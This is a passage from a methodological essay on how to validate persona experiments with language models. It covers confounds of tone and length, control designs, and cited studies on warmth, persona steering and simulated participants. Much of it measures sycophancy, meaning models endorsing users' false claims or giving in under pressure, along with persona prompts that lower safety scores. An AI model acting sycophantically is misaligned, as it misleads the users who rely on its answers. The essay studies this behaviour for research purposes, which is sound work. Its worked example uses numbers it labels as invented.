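For Llama 70B, the first difference is −4.8 and the second is +7.1. If fine-tuning had no effect (F = 0), warmth lowered the score by 4.8 points and coldness raised it by 7.1. But if fine-tuning lowered the score by 4.8 points, warmth had no effect and coldness raised it by 11.9. The data fit both explanations equally well, because W − K is −11.9 points in each. Direct, concise answers might well help a model give the right fact, so researchers can't assume that coldness has no effect (K = 0).

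F could be estimated by training a model on the original answers. Shi and colleagues did this with 15,870 conversations from the same source and compared the resulting models with models trained on warm rewrites. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, across TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, calculated from their results.

| Model | Original answers | Warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|
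| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.3 | −6.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | −5.7 | −6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | −9.0 | −5.3 |
| Average | −6.3 | −5.9 |

Training on the original answers did as much damage, on average, as training on the warm ones. The warm models did sound different, and a judge gave their answers to mental health questions much higher marks. Shi and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions caused much of the damage, and that warmth is not the root cause.

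This is a serious challenge, but it doesn't show that F was equally large in the *Nature* experiment. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as much training data and only small models. Their training also did more general damage. For example, Qwen3's score on a programming test fell from 76% to 63% after training on the original answers. Most of the warm models in the *Nature* study did about as well as before on general benchmarks. Shi and colleagues also scored answers differently, using multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA and requiring an exact match on TriviaQA, which could penalise a chatty answer that contains the right fact.

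Their experiment is also a weak test of whether warmth increases sycophancy. Before any fine-tuning, the three models already sided with the user on about 94% to 96% of the sycophancy questions, so the rate could not rise much further.

Shi and colleagues also tried training data that matched the tests more closely, using warm answers that GPT-4o wrote to 4,803 examples from ten datasets. Average accuracy on the same three benchmarks fell by only about 0.6 points. But many of the examples came from the same datasets as the test questions, so practice could have offset a loss of accuracy caused by warmth. On MASK, which tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the warm models still lost 9 to 23 points. Versions trained to vary their tone by subject did better on MASK in all three cases. Warmth may therefore affect honesty even where it has little effect on factual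 recall, although the varied training also included firm replies meant to discourage sycophancy.

The direct way to resolve the disagreement is to fine-tune the five *Nature* models on neutral versions of the original 1,617 conversations, with the same settings. To make these versions, GPT-4o should paraphrase the answers without changing their tone. Otherwise the warm and neutral models would differ both in warmth and in whether GPT-4o had rewritten their training data.

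### Why adjusting for length is a weak control

Adding length to a regression can remove a real effect or create a false one, even though it seems to compare warm and original answers of the same length. Length is partly a result of the induction, and adjusting for anything that happens after the treatment carries this risk.

Adjusting for length removes a real effect when length is part of how the trait works, for instance if a warm style leaves out technical details the answer needed. The adjusted figure of 6.99 points excludes such errors, so it measures a narrower effect than the unadjusted 7.43.

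Adjusting for answer length can make warmth appear to affect errors when it doesn't. Suppose the original and warm models both get 10% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones wrong. The original model gives short answers to easy questions and long answers to hard ones, while the warm model always gives short answers.

| | Original model | Warm model |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 50 easy: 5 wrong (10%) | 50 easy and 50 hard: 30 wrong (30%) |
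| Long answers | 50 hard: 25 wrong (50%) | none |
| All answers | 30 of 100 wrong | 30 of 100 wrong |

The models are equally accurate overall, but among short answers the warm model has an error rate of 30% and the original model 10%. The original model gives short answers only to easy questions, so a researcher who adjusted for length would wrongly conclude that warmth causes 20 extra errors per 100 answers.

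Adjusting for the difficulty of each question would fix this example. The regression in the warmth study adjusted for the model and the question set, but not for individual questions, which vary a lot in difficulty within a set such as MedQA. Even when answering the same question, a model may write more when it is unsure, and researchers can't observe that uncertainty directly. The figure of 0.32 points per 100 characters therefore describes how accuracy varied with length among the answers the models gave, not how accuracy would change if the models had to write 100 characters more.

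The length adjustment is still worth reporting, especially when it changes the estimate so little. In the warmth study, length could explain the whole effect only if the bias in its coefficient were implausibly large. If the estimate had fallen from 7.43 to 3, the regression alone couldn't have shown whether length was a confound, part of the effect of warmth or a sign of something else.

### Building the control into the experiment

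A researcher can instead set the length. The crudest method is a token limit, but this cuts off some answers before they reach a conclusion, more often in the condition with longer answers. For this reason, the 300-token limit in the warmth study probably affected the original models more. An instruction to write about 80 words is better, as long as the researcher checks that answers in both conditions follow it. The instruction should also appear in the same place in every prompt. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found that the position of a formatting instruction changed how often models gave in to users, independently of its wording.

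Two responses of equal length can devote different amounts of text to the answer. If a warm model uses 30 of its 80 words for sympathy, it has 50 left for the answer, while a cold model has all 80. Researchers can have the model give its final answer in a separate field and score only that field, which also keeps tone from affecting the score. However, if warmth matters only when a model can write freely, a strict format may suppress the effect under study. It's therefore best to run the experiment both with and without the format.

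Researchers can also randomise length. If they randomly give half the warm answers and half the original answers a target of 50 words, and the rest a target of 150, they can fairly estimate the effect of the length instruction. If warmth raises errors by 7 points at both targets, the usual difference in length between warm and original answers probably isn't responsible.

Content-preserving rewrites are the best way to find out whether a judge is responding to tone. The researcher has another model rewrite the friendly answers plainly and the plain ones in a friendly way, then scores them all again. If the claims stay the same, any change in the scores comes from the wording. Someone has to check a sample by hand, because the rewriting model may correct a mistake or soften a firm statement. This test can reveal a bias in the measurement, but it can't show whether a friendly tone led the original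 model to make different claims, because the rewrites keep the claims it had already made.

To test whether tone alone explains an effect, the researcher needs a *tone-only control*, a prompt that changes how the model writes but doesn't describe a disposition. For an agreeable chatbot, it might read "Use a friendly, informal tone, but judge every claim exactly as you otherwise would." If this prompt raises endorsement of false claims as much as the agreeable prompt does, the experiment gives no reason to attribute the increase to agreeableness.

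Whether it is fair to control for a friendly tone depends on how the trait is defined. Agreeableness includes trusting people and giving way in disagreements, and someone can do both in a flat tone, so a friendly tone is mostly a side effect. Warmth, as the *Nature* study defines it, is largely how friendly the text seems. Subtracting the effect of a friendly tone would then remove much of the trait, and a small remaining effect wouldn't show that warmth is harmless. Studies of warmth should instead control for things outside the definition, such as concision and formatting.

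An *opposite-trait control*, such as cold fine-tuning, keeps the procedure the same and reverses the trait. Side effects that any version of the procedure would have cancel in the comparison, but anything that reverses along with the trait, like the concision of the cold answers, does not. The researcher therefore has to match the opposite versions on length, formality and formatting, and then measure the outputs to confirm that they still match. The control also can't show whether the trait or its opposite caused the difference, as the Llama 70B results illustrate. Adding a neutral condition solves this problem.

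When the trait and the tone can vary separately, the most informative design tests every combination of the two, as Nagao and colleagues did with personality and style. In the earlier invented example, the agreeable chatbot endorsed 30 of 100 false claims and the blunt one endorsed 10. Suppose the agreeable chatbot also had a friendly tone and the blunt one a plain tone, and the researcher now tests an agreeable chatbot with a plain tone and a blunt one with a friendly tone.

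| | Friendly tone | Plain tone |
|---|---|---|
| Gives way in disagreements | 30% | 24% |
| Stands firm in disagreements | 14% | 10% |

Giving way raises endorsement by 16 points when the tone is friendly and 14 when it is plain, an average of 15. A friendly tone raises it by 6 points when the chatbot gives way and 4 when it stands firm, an average of 5. About three quarters of the original 20-point difference comes from the disposition and one quarter from the tone. If the friendly chatbot that stands firm had endorsed 28% of false claims instead of 14% (bottom left cell), it would have endorsed almost as many as the friendly one that gives way, and most of the apparent effect of agreeableness would have come from tone.

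## What a result from a manipulated persona can show

Suppose a researcher has separated disposition from tone, and the agreeable chatbot still endorses 15 more false claims per 100 than the blunt one. The researcher could conclude that this prompt makes this model more sycophantic, that agreeableness makes this model more sycophantic, that it has the same effect in other models, or that people should be wary of friendly chatbots. The same result could be cited for all four conclusions, but each needs more evidence than the one before.

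### Four claims

| Claim | In the sycophancy example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Induction claim | This prompt makes this model endorse more false claims. | A fair comparison between conditions, with enough different test items |
| Trait claim | Agreeableness makes it endorse more. | Signs of the trait in unrelated situations, and measures or controls for whatever else the prompt may have changed |
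| Generality claim | The same happens with other wordings, inductions and models. | Repetition with inductions built in different ways, checked separately in each model |
| Real-world claim | Friendly products, or agreeable people, behave this way. | For products, realistic prompts, users and trait levels; for people, data from human experiments |

In the two-path equation, the induction claim is about ΔY, the whole difference between conditions. The trait claim is about bΔT, the part of that difference that runs through the trait. The generality claim is that b is similar elsewhere.

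Researchers don't always need to establish every claim. A company that wants to know how its system prompt affects its own product needs the induction claim and realistic conversations, but not the trait claim that the prompt really induces agreeableness. If the company plans to rewrite the prompt while keeping the chatbot agreeable, it also needs the trait claim, because the effect may have come from wording that the rewrite would remove.

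### What a paired comparison can attribute

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, tested eight open models with up to 14 billion parameters on six benchmarks. For each Big Five trait, they identified the neurons that were active more often in high-trait than in low-trait text, and those with the opposite pattern. They then steered each model by boosting one set and suppressing the other while it answered the benchmark questions. This gave ten personas, one for each pole of each trait.

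Every persona answered the same questions as the unsteered model, with no randomness in the sampling. The paper concludes that "any performance deviation is exclusively attributable to the induced persona configuration". This is right if "persona configuration" means the whole intervention on the neurons. Pairing removes differences between questions, and deterministic sampling removes most of the random variation in the answers, so e is small. But cΔC, the effect of everything else the intervention changed, remains. The design therefore supports the induction claim very well but leaves the trait claim open.

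The results give a reason to doubt the trait claim. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, all ten personas raised accuracy, by 10.9 to 15.1 percentage points on average across four models. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, all ten lowered it, and the introverted persona lowered it by 39.5 points. Two opposite personas can be split into a shared effect and an effect of the pole:

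shared effect = (high + low) / 2

pole effect = (high − low) / 2

Here "high" and "low" are the changes from the unsteered model. On IFEval, no trait can have a pole effect larger than (15.1 − 10.9)/2 = 2.1 points, while every trait has a shared effect of at least 10.9 points. Both extremes of one trait might help a model follow instructions, but this is unlikely to be true of all five traits. A more likely cause is something the interventions have in common, such as a change in how the model lays out its answers.

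Comparing the poles with each other removes the shared effect, and Chen, Wang and colleagues did this too. Averaged over models and benchmarks, high openness scored 11.2 points above low openness, and high extraversion scored 10.4 points above low extraversion. This is better evidence, but steering toward one pole may damage a model more than steering toward the other. Ordinary chat models tend to rate themselves above the midpoint on openness, so steering one toward low openness probably takes it further from its usual state. A control with random neurons would have helped, but Chen, Wang and colleagues report none and rely on earlier validation of the method instead of a new trait check.

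Steering vectors can show the same pattern. Wu and Henriksson (*Persona Matters*, 2026) steered three models toward seven traits and their opposites while the models answered school exam questions. In Qwen3-4B, steering toward each of the seven opposites lowered answer quality, and "serious" and "factual" were among the most damaging directions. A vector that makes a model more factual should not make its science and reading answers much worse. Wu and Henriksson conclude that persona vectors often perturb the model instead of changing its style in a controlled way.

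### Prompts that describe the outcome

When a prompt sets the persona, the main threat to the trait claim is often the prompt's wording. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) prompted five models to be high, medium or low in each Big Five trait and tested them on knowledge, truthfulness, ethics and sycophancy. They also gave every persona a 300-item personality questionnaire. The low-conscientiousness prompt produced the most striking results.

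| Model | Self-rated conscientiousness (1–5) | Change in MMLU (points) | Change in TruthfulQA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.05 to 1.10 | −16.8 | −38.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.88 to 1.02 | −8.0 | −28.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.70 to 1.05 | −2.7 | −12.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.37 to 1.27 | −1.1 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.83 to 1.28 | −4.6 | +1.0 |

GPT-4.1 received an instruction to "respond in a way that matches this description", followed by a description of someone extremely lazy, negligent and careless. A model can follow that instruction by answering the questions carelessly, so the fall in GPT-4.1's scores may show only that it is good at following instructions.

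The same description included "extremely unsure". In the sycophancy test, the researchers challenged the model's answers and counted how often it changed them. GPT-4.1 did so 9.5% of the time without a persona and 98.8% of the time with the low-conscientiousness persona. The prompt for high agreeableness, the trait most people would expect to matter, raised the rate only to 16.0%. The phrase "extremely unsure" could explain the result at least as well as low conscientiousness does.

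Fitz and colleagues argue that personality affects safety separately from capability, because some prompts changed the safety scores but not the general knowledge scores. For example, prompting for low agreeableness cut GPT-4.1's score on commonsense ethics from 71.4% to 41.3%, while its MMLU score fell by less than a point. This is good evidence that the prompt didn't damage the model's performance in general. But the adjectives for low agreeableness included "immoral" and "dishonest", so the prompt again described the outcome being measured.

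The questionnaire scores also show that prompts aimed at one trait changed others. In GPT-4.1, the low-conscientiousness prompt raised neuroticism from 2.47 to 3.85 and lowered agreeableness from 4.13 to 2.85. The "medium" prompts, which described the character as neither high nor low on one trait, put all five traits between 3.00 and 3.37. These prompts all raised GPT-4.1's TruthfulQA score, by 2 to 5 points. Since each of them moved every trait toward the midpoint, the gain from "medium conscientiousness" can't be attributed to conscientiousness.

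After the low-conscientiousness prompt, all five models gave themselves almost the same questionnaire score, but the changes in their TruthfulQA scores ranged from a large fall to a slight rise. For each point of change in the questionnaire score, the TruthfulQA score changed by about 13 points in GPT-4.1 and 2.5 in DeepSeek-V3, and it moved in the opposite direction in Llama 3 8B. Either conscientiousness has very different effects in different models, or the questionnaire score measures how well a model has understood the description and does little to predict how the model will act on it.

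Fitz and colleagues tested other wordings by rewriting the prompts in poetic, academic and childlike styles, reordering the adjectives and varying the request that followed. On average across these variants, the low-conscientiousness prompts still produced scores about 13 points lower than the high-conscientiousness prompts on TruthfulQA and 4 points lower on MMLU. The effect evidently doesn't depend on exact wording, but changing the style and order leaves the content of the description intact. The researchers say that separating real trait effects from prompt artefacts would require systematically varying prompts and models.

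As with agreeableness, a better prompt would avoid mentioning the outcome being measured and describe, for example, a character who forgets birthdays, pays bills late and keeps losing the car keys. If MMLU scores still fell, low conscientiousness would be a much more plausible cause.

### When the persona hides the effect

Researchers also use personas to test whether a trait changes the size of another effect. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) includes an experiment on reciprocity, the tendency to help someone who has just done you a favour. A scripted character either did the model a favour or didn't, then made a burdensome request. The model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, had an agreeable persona, a disagreeable one or none.

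The agreeable persona complied 100% of the time and the disagreeable one almost never did, with or without the favour. The measured effect of the favour was therefore about zero for both. As Bose puts it, "the experiment measures the persona, not the effect". Neither persona had room to show a difference, so the result does not show that agreeable and disagreeable characters are equally indifferent to favours.

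A simple model of the choice shows how this *outcome saturation* works. Let p be the persona's push toward complying and f the favour's push:

P(comply) = 1 / (1 + e^−(p + f))

If p is 0, a favour worth f = 1 raises compliance from 50% to 73%. If p is 6, the same favour raises it from 99.75% to 99.91%, and an experiment would need a very large number of trials to detect this. The favour has the same effect on the underlying scale in both cases.

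Researchers can detect saturation in a pilot by measuring the outcome in each persona without the treatment. If the rate is near 0% or 100%, they can weaken the persona or change the size of the request until the rate is somewhere in the middle. It also helps to remove any overlap between the persona and the outcome. The agreeable character in this study "values group harmony highly", which comes close to an instruction to comply. Bose recognises this and states the induction claim accurately and with more care than most papers, describing the persona results as effects of two prompt sentences without claiming that they show what agreeableness does.

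### Repeating the result

Testing the same prompt in ten models is weaker evidence for the trait claim than it seems, because all ten results share any confounds in the prompt's wording. If a prompt for conscientiousness mentions following rules, and that phrase makes models refuse more dangerous requests, the results from every model that understands the phrase will appear to confirm that conscientiousness improves safety.

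*Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting with steering for 25 personas in four models, and ranked the personas by how often they led to unsafe answers. With prompting, the rankings were similar in every pair of models, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.96, but they did not predict the rankings with steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, a persona high in both conscientiousness and agreeableness was among the safest when prompted and the least safe when steered. In two of the other models, the choice of persona made little difference under steering.

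Steering may have been stronger than prompting, so Li, Yang and colleagues adjusted the steering until both methods expressed the personas about equally strongly in harmless conversations. The persona still switched from safe to unsafe, but a persona low in conscientiousness did not. With the weakest steering, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.90, but the reported p-value of 0.037 suggests that the correlation was based on only five personas.

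A researcher who used only prompts would have seen a consistent result in four models and had good reason to believe the generality claim. The steering results show that the claim holds for prompts in these models but not for inductions more broadly. They also weaken the trait claim. If two procedures meant to induce conscientiousness and agreeableness have opposite effects on safety, at least one effect must come from something besides the traits, unless the traits work differently under the two procedures. Agreement between prompting and steering would have been stronger evidence than agreement between models given the same prompt, because a prompt and a steering vector are less likely to share a confound.

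It also matters whether the test materials are new to the model. Bose also adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people give an obviously wrong answer before the participant replies. When the prompt named the experiment and gave the model an agreeable persona, Llama 3.3 70B went along with the group 46.2% of the time on the classic line-comparison task. It did so 3.8% of the time on an equivalent task with invented symbols. Asch's experiment probably appeared many times in the model's training data, so the higher rate may partly reflect what the model had learned about how participants behave.

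Each new model also needs its own trait check. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), a study of simulated social networks, validated its personality prompts separately in every model before the main experiment. It excluded two models that failed and reported the details. To pass, a model's scores had to be in the right order and change enough between prompts. The size of the change matters because a model that scores 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 under prompts for low, medium and high extraversion has a perfect rank correlation, even though its extraversion has barely changed.

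Differences in the size of an effect are harder to interpret than differences in its direction. Wu and Henriksson found that steering toward a trait changed answer quality by an average of 0.172 on a scale from 0 to 1 in Qwen3-4B, but by only 0.021 in Qwen3-32B. The larger model may be more robust, or the steering may have been effectively weaker in it, since both models had the same steering coefficient. The warmth study is stronger than most by these standards because it trained five models, included a cold control and also tested prompts.

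### Matching people's averages

Researchers who simulate people often defend their personas by showing that the averages look human. Nakajima (2026) examined how much this establishes in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*. Nakajima gave GPT-4.1 sixteen one-sentence personas and had it play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. After each round, there was either a 10% or a 90% chance of another. A higher chance gives players more reason to cooperate, and Nakajima measured how much it changed their first move, using two wordings of the sentence that stated the chance.

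| Cooperation in the first round | 10% chance of another round | 90% chance | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 34.9% | 43.2% | 8.3 |
| Reworded and moved | 42.7% | 50.5% | 7.8 |

Nakajima set a human reference range of 36% to 63% before collecting the data. Three of the four averages fell inside it, and the fourth missed by about one point. But the 95% intervals for the two treatment effects ran from roughly −17 or −18 to +33 points, so the experiment couldn't show whether a likely future made the personas cooperate more, less or the same.

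The averages are a weak check. If each condition only has to fall between 36% and 63%, the difference between them can be anything from −27 to +27 points, so a panel that responds to the treatment in the wrong direction can pass.

The mix of personas also made it easy to get a plausible average. Eight of the sixteen had mostly cooperative traits, such as patience, and cooperated 62% to 87% of the time, depending on the condition. The other eight cooperated 8% to 18% of the time. With equal numbers of each, the average had to be near the middle. If the panel had contained three cooperative personas for every uncooperative one, both averages under the original wording would have risen by 13 points, while the treatment effect would have changed only from 8.3 to 7.8. An experimenter could adjust the mix until the averages matched people's without making the response to the treatment any more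 realistic.

Rewording the sentence about the next round raised cooperation in the panel by 7 to 8 points, about as much as raising the chance of that round from 10% to 90%. In GPT-4.1 without a persona, the same change raised cooperation from 0 of 40 choices to 37 of 40. The two versions of the sentence meant the same thing but appeared in different places, so either the wording or the position could be responsible.

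Nakajima's panel was too small to show whether the simulated treatment effects were wrong. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used much more data, from an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw either one of 11 messages about climate change or no message. Three small models simulated each participant from a profile, and Li and Ji compared these models with ordinary regression models fitted to the human data. All outcomes were on a scale from 0 to 100.

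| Average error (points) | Language models | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Individual responses | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 to 23.7 |
| Treatment effects | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The language models were nearly as good as regression at reproducing responses, but their errors on treatment effects were about twice as large. Across countries, the two kinds of error had a correlation of only 0.10. A treatment effect is a difference between conditions, so errors in the responses can cancel out or add up. A simulation that is 20 points too high in both conditions gets the effect right. One that is 3 points too low in one condition and 3 points too high in the other reproduces the responses much more closely but gets the effect wrong by 6 points.

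Li and Ji found that giving the models examples from similar respondents produced the most realistic answers but increased the error in the treatment effect in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. The models also exaggerated the link between beliefs and actions. The correlation between believing in climate change and doing a tedious task to get trees planted was 0.11 among the human participants and 0.39 among those simulated by GPT-4o-mini. A message that changes beliefs will therefore seem to change behaviour too in the simulation.

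That study used small models that are no longer current, and it covered only climate messages. Nakajima also cites more encouraging work by Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer, in which language models predicted 469 effects from 70 survey experiments. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, though they tended to be too large. However, the models forecast results from a description of each study rather than playing the participants one at a time.

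Chen, Wang and colleagues report that the effects of their personas matched the relations between personality and thinking found in humans in 14 of 19 comparisons, or 73.68%. Guessing would match at least that many about 3% of the time if the comparisons were independent, but they aren't, because they share models and benchmarks. The percentages given for individual traits also imply at least 23 comparisons rather than 19.

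Even a reliable match would have other explanations. The predictions mostly favour the desirable pole of each trait, such as high openness or low neuroticism, which is also the pole nearer to the default Assistant. If steering does more damage the further it moves a model from its default, it will produce the same pattern whether or not the model thinks like a human.

### Having a trait or playing a part

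A restaurant hires an actor to play a rude waiter. Customers' reactions to the actor are good evidence of how customers react to rude waiters, because the behaviour they see is the same. But if the actor also takes money from the till, the theft is weak evidence about whether rude waiters steal. The actor may have had unrelated reasons, or may have thought stealing was part of the role.

When a prompt calls a chatbot agreeable, the chatbot may act as it has learned agreeable characters act. In that case, the experiment measures what the model associates with the word. Feng, Fang and Evans confirmed that their prompts moved every trait score in the right direction, but wrote that this "establishes legibility, not fidelity". The scores showed only that the models had understood which trait the prompt named.

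A result from a prompted persona may not support a claim about dispositions. Suppose a researcher finds that a chatbot prompted to be agreeable hides bad news from users, and concludes that agreeable models are less honest. This conclusion implies that a model trained to be agreeable will also hide bad news, even when nothing in its input mentions agreeableness. That may be false if the prompted chatbot was only acting out a stereotype of agreeable people.

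A model's self-descriptions can't establish how a persona affects its behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) measured 11 models' self-reports and behaviour in separate conversations. Personas made the self-reports more stable in 75% of model-task combinations. But some models lost the link between self-reports and behaviour when the two were measured separately, and personas did not restore it in any of them. Personas also weakened the link in the two models that had kept it. *The Personality Illusion* similarly reports a gap between personas and behaviour.

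Better tests check for the trait in situations where the description gives no guidance. A researcher can see whether the chatbot still gives in after 30 turns on another subject, or whether it stays agreeable when a user asks it to be blunt. The researcher can also fine-tune a model on agreeable conversations about everyday matters, then test its honesty with no persona in the prompt. These tests show how widely and persistently the behaviour appears, which is what a claim about a disposition predicts, but they don't prove that the model has a trait in the way a person does.

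The distinction between the two is also less clear for models than for people. If the default Assistant is itself a character that training has brought out, as the persona selection model proposes, there may be no actor behind the character whose own traits researchers could measure instead. A trained character and a prompted one would then differ mainly in how hard they are to dislodge.

For other questions, the distinction doesn't matter. If a health company's system prompt makes a chatbot endorse a dangerous myth, the user is misled whether the chatbot is agreeable or just playing someone agreeable. Nor does it matter in most experiments where people talk to an altered model, because participants respond to the text they read. Those studies still need to establish what varied in the text. If the warm version also gave shorter answers, it is wrong to call the treatment "warmth".

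### What persona experiments are good for

The induction claim is often useful by itself, because one reproducible example is enough to show that a model can fail badly, whichever trait caused it. GPT-4.1's fall of almost 39 points on TruthfulQA is weak evidence about conscientiousness, but it shows that a few adjectives in the system prompt can greatly change a safety score. An evaluator who tests only the default Assistant would miss this. Researchers found another failure, the neutrality gap, by giving models personas and comparing their choices.

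These experiments are also fast and cheap. Bose, an independent researcher, released 41,904 trials. Recruiting people for that many would take a large grant. Researchers can also rerun a model with a different personality and no memory of the first session, which they can't do with a person. A researcher who suspects that one phrase in a persona causes an effect can delete the phrase and have an answer the same day.

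Unexpected results can suggest new hypotheses. In another of Bose's experiments, the model had to divide points between members of two groups. In one version, it refused 23.8% of the time without a persona, 2.5% with the agreeable persona and 1.9% with the disagreeable one. Since opposite personas had nearly the same effect, agreeableness can't explain the drop. Perhaps any assigned identity makes the model more willing to do the task. Bose suggests testing this by giving the model a name but no personality.

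Li and Ji recommend using treatment effects from simulated participants to generate hypotheses and screen designs before a human study. For example, a public health agency with 40 possible messages could simulate responses to all of them and test the five most promising on people. It would miss some good messages, but the human experiment would protect it from adopting a bad one.

Comparisons are so easy to run that false discoveries become a risk. Nakajima tested 32 combinations of persona and wording for a response to the chance of another round, and one seemed to show it. Outside reviewers then pointed out that the analysis had not corrected for the number of combinations. With 32 independent tests and a 5% false-positive rate in each, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. Later analyses of the same data gave conflicting answers, and Nakajima now treats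 the result as something to replicate. The reviewers could find the problem because every prompt and answer had been archived, which also lets anyone rerun the analysis without calling the model again. A replication would need new runs, with the persona, wording and sample size fixed in advance.

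## A complete validation worked through with numbers

This example tests whether agreeableness makes a chatbot endorse false claims. The experiment and its results are invented, but a real experiment would need the same calculations.

### The plan

Before running anything, the researcher defines agreeableness in writing as giving way in disagreements, trusting people and helping them. The definition excludes friendly wording. It also excludes agreeing about facts, because that is the outcome. The rival explanations are a friendly tone, a change in another Big Five trait, a longer prompt, longer answers and the effect of having any character at all.

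To separate these, the researcher invents six characters and writes three prompts of equal length for each. One is a woman who repairs bicycles.

- The baseline prompt adds only neutral details, such as where her shop is and when it opens.
- The friendly-tone prompt replaces half of those details with an instruction to write in a warm, informal way.
- The agreeable prompt keeps the tone instruction and replaces the remaining details with examples of her behaviour. She lets customers move their appointments and lends tools to her neighbours.

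Every prompt also asks for answers of about 80 words, and the researcher checks that the model complies.

The neutral details are there because extra words can change behaviour by themselves. In one test from *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Llama 3.1 8B gave in to a user's objection 59.5% of the time. The rate was 70.0% when the user added "I have been looking at this particular question again this evening", but the test had only 38 questions, so some of the increase may be due to chance.

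The same paper's audit of SycEval, a sycophancy benchmark, shows that a missing control can hide the direction of an effect. SycEval's developers reported that models give in more when a user objects before they answer than when the user objects afterwards. However, the early objections always named an alternative answer, and the milder late ones did not. On open-ended questions, Llama adopted the user's answer 12.4 percentage points more often after early objections. Adding late objections that named an answer showed that naming an answer raised the rate by 26.8 points, while objecting early lowered it by 14.4 points. The friendly-tone prompts are the equivalent control in this validation.

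The researcher randomly divides 1,200 false claims into six sets of 200, one for each character. All three of a character's prompts get the same set, so each condition produces 1,200 answers.

The plan also needs numerical pass marks. Ren and colleagues chose their prompts using 162 test cases and tested them on 477 others. To pass, a prompt could shift the unrelated choice in at most 5% of cases and had to keep at least 90% of the intended effect. This experiment uses the following pass marks.

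- Agreeableness must rise by at least 1 point on a scale from 1 to 5.
- No other trait may move more than half as far as agreeableness.
- A trait counts as unchanged only if the data rule out a change of 0.4 points or more.
- The main comparison is between the agreeable and friendly-tone prompts, and its 95% interval must exclude zero.

Choosing the main comparison in advance matters because the more comparisons a study makes, the stricter each test has to be. One result in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* had a p-value of 0.0059, which was significant after correcting for the six primary tests (threshold 0.0167) but not after correcting for all 41 comparisons (threshold 0.0021). The researchers reported both outcomes, but a less careful team could have reported only the favourable one.

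*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) recommends registering the plan in two stages. Researchers first register how they will develop and validate their measures, then add the final protocol before collecting the main data. This lets them improve prompts during the pilot but not after seeing the outcome.

### The checks

Separate copies of the model respond to everyday situations that involve no factual claims. A judge that can't see the prompts rates each trait from 1 to 5. The table shows how far the agreeable prompts moved each rating from the baseline, averaged over the six characters.

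| Trait | Change from baseline |
|---|---|
| Agreeableness | +1.8 |
| Extraversion | +1.1 |
| Neuroticism | −0.9 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.3 |
| Openness | +0.1 |

The prompts pass on agreeableness but fail on spillover. Extraversion moved 1.1/1.8 = 0.61 times as far as agreeableness, which is above the limit of 0.5. In a real pilot, the researcher should now rewrite the prompts, but this example keeps them to show the consequences of the failure.

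### The outcome

The table shows the percentage of false claims that the model endorsed.

| Character | Baseline | Friendly tone | Agreeable | Agreeable minus friendly (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle repairer | 21 | 35 | 33 | −2 |
| Librarian | 18 | 32 | 34 | +2 |
| Baker | 20 | 31 | 38 | +7 |
| Bus driver | 22 | 29 | 39 | +10 |
| Tailor | 19 | 29 | 40 | +11 |
| Gardener | 20 | 30 | 44 | +14 |
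| **Average** | **20** | **31** | **38** | **+7** |

The agreeable prompts raised endorsement by 18 points. A friendly tone alone raised it by 11, which leaves 7 points for the descriptions of agreeable behaviour.

There are two ways to calculate the uncertainty around those 7 points. If the researcher treats all 1,200 answers in each condition as independent, the standard error is

√(0.38 × 0.62/1200 + 0.31 × 0.69/1200) = 0.019, or 1.9 points

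and the 95% interval is 7 ± 3.8. If the researcher instead treats each character's difference as one observation, there are only six observations, with a standard deviation of 6 points. The interval is then

7 ± 2.571 × 6/√6 = 7 ± 6.3

The multiplier is 2.571 instead of the usual 1.96 because six observations give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

### Why the wording is the unit

The narrow interval, 7 ± 3.8, estimates the result of testing the same prompts on new claims. The wide one, 7 ± 6.3, also allows for new characters and new descriptions of agreeableness. A conclusion about agreeableness has to hold for other reasonable descriptions of it, so it needs the wide interval.

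*Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, by Wells and Windschitl, describes the same problem in experiments with people. Several studies had asked whether mock jurors find child witnesses less credible than adults. Most used one child and one adult reading the same script, and the results conflicted. When Wells and two colleagues used 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, they found much more variation within each age group than between groups. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult. Wells and Windschitl say that a study comparing one child with one adult has a "functional sample size" of one, however many people take part.

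Their trick for spotting the problem, replacing the name of the category with the name of the example, also works for prompts. "Agreeableness raised endorsement by 14 points" sounds like a general finding, but when we rewrite it as "Our description of an agreeable gardener raised endorsement by 14 points", it becomes obvious that somebody should try another description.

Lin applies this reasoning to language models. In a study that compares prompts within one model, the experimental unit is the prompt condition, so treating each response as an independent participant is *pseudoreplication*. Averaging each prompt's answers before comparing the prompts, as in this example, is sound when every prompt has the same number of answers. If all six characters had responded to the same 200 claims, the researcher would also need to account for variation among the claims, for example with a mixed-effects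 model.

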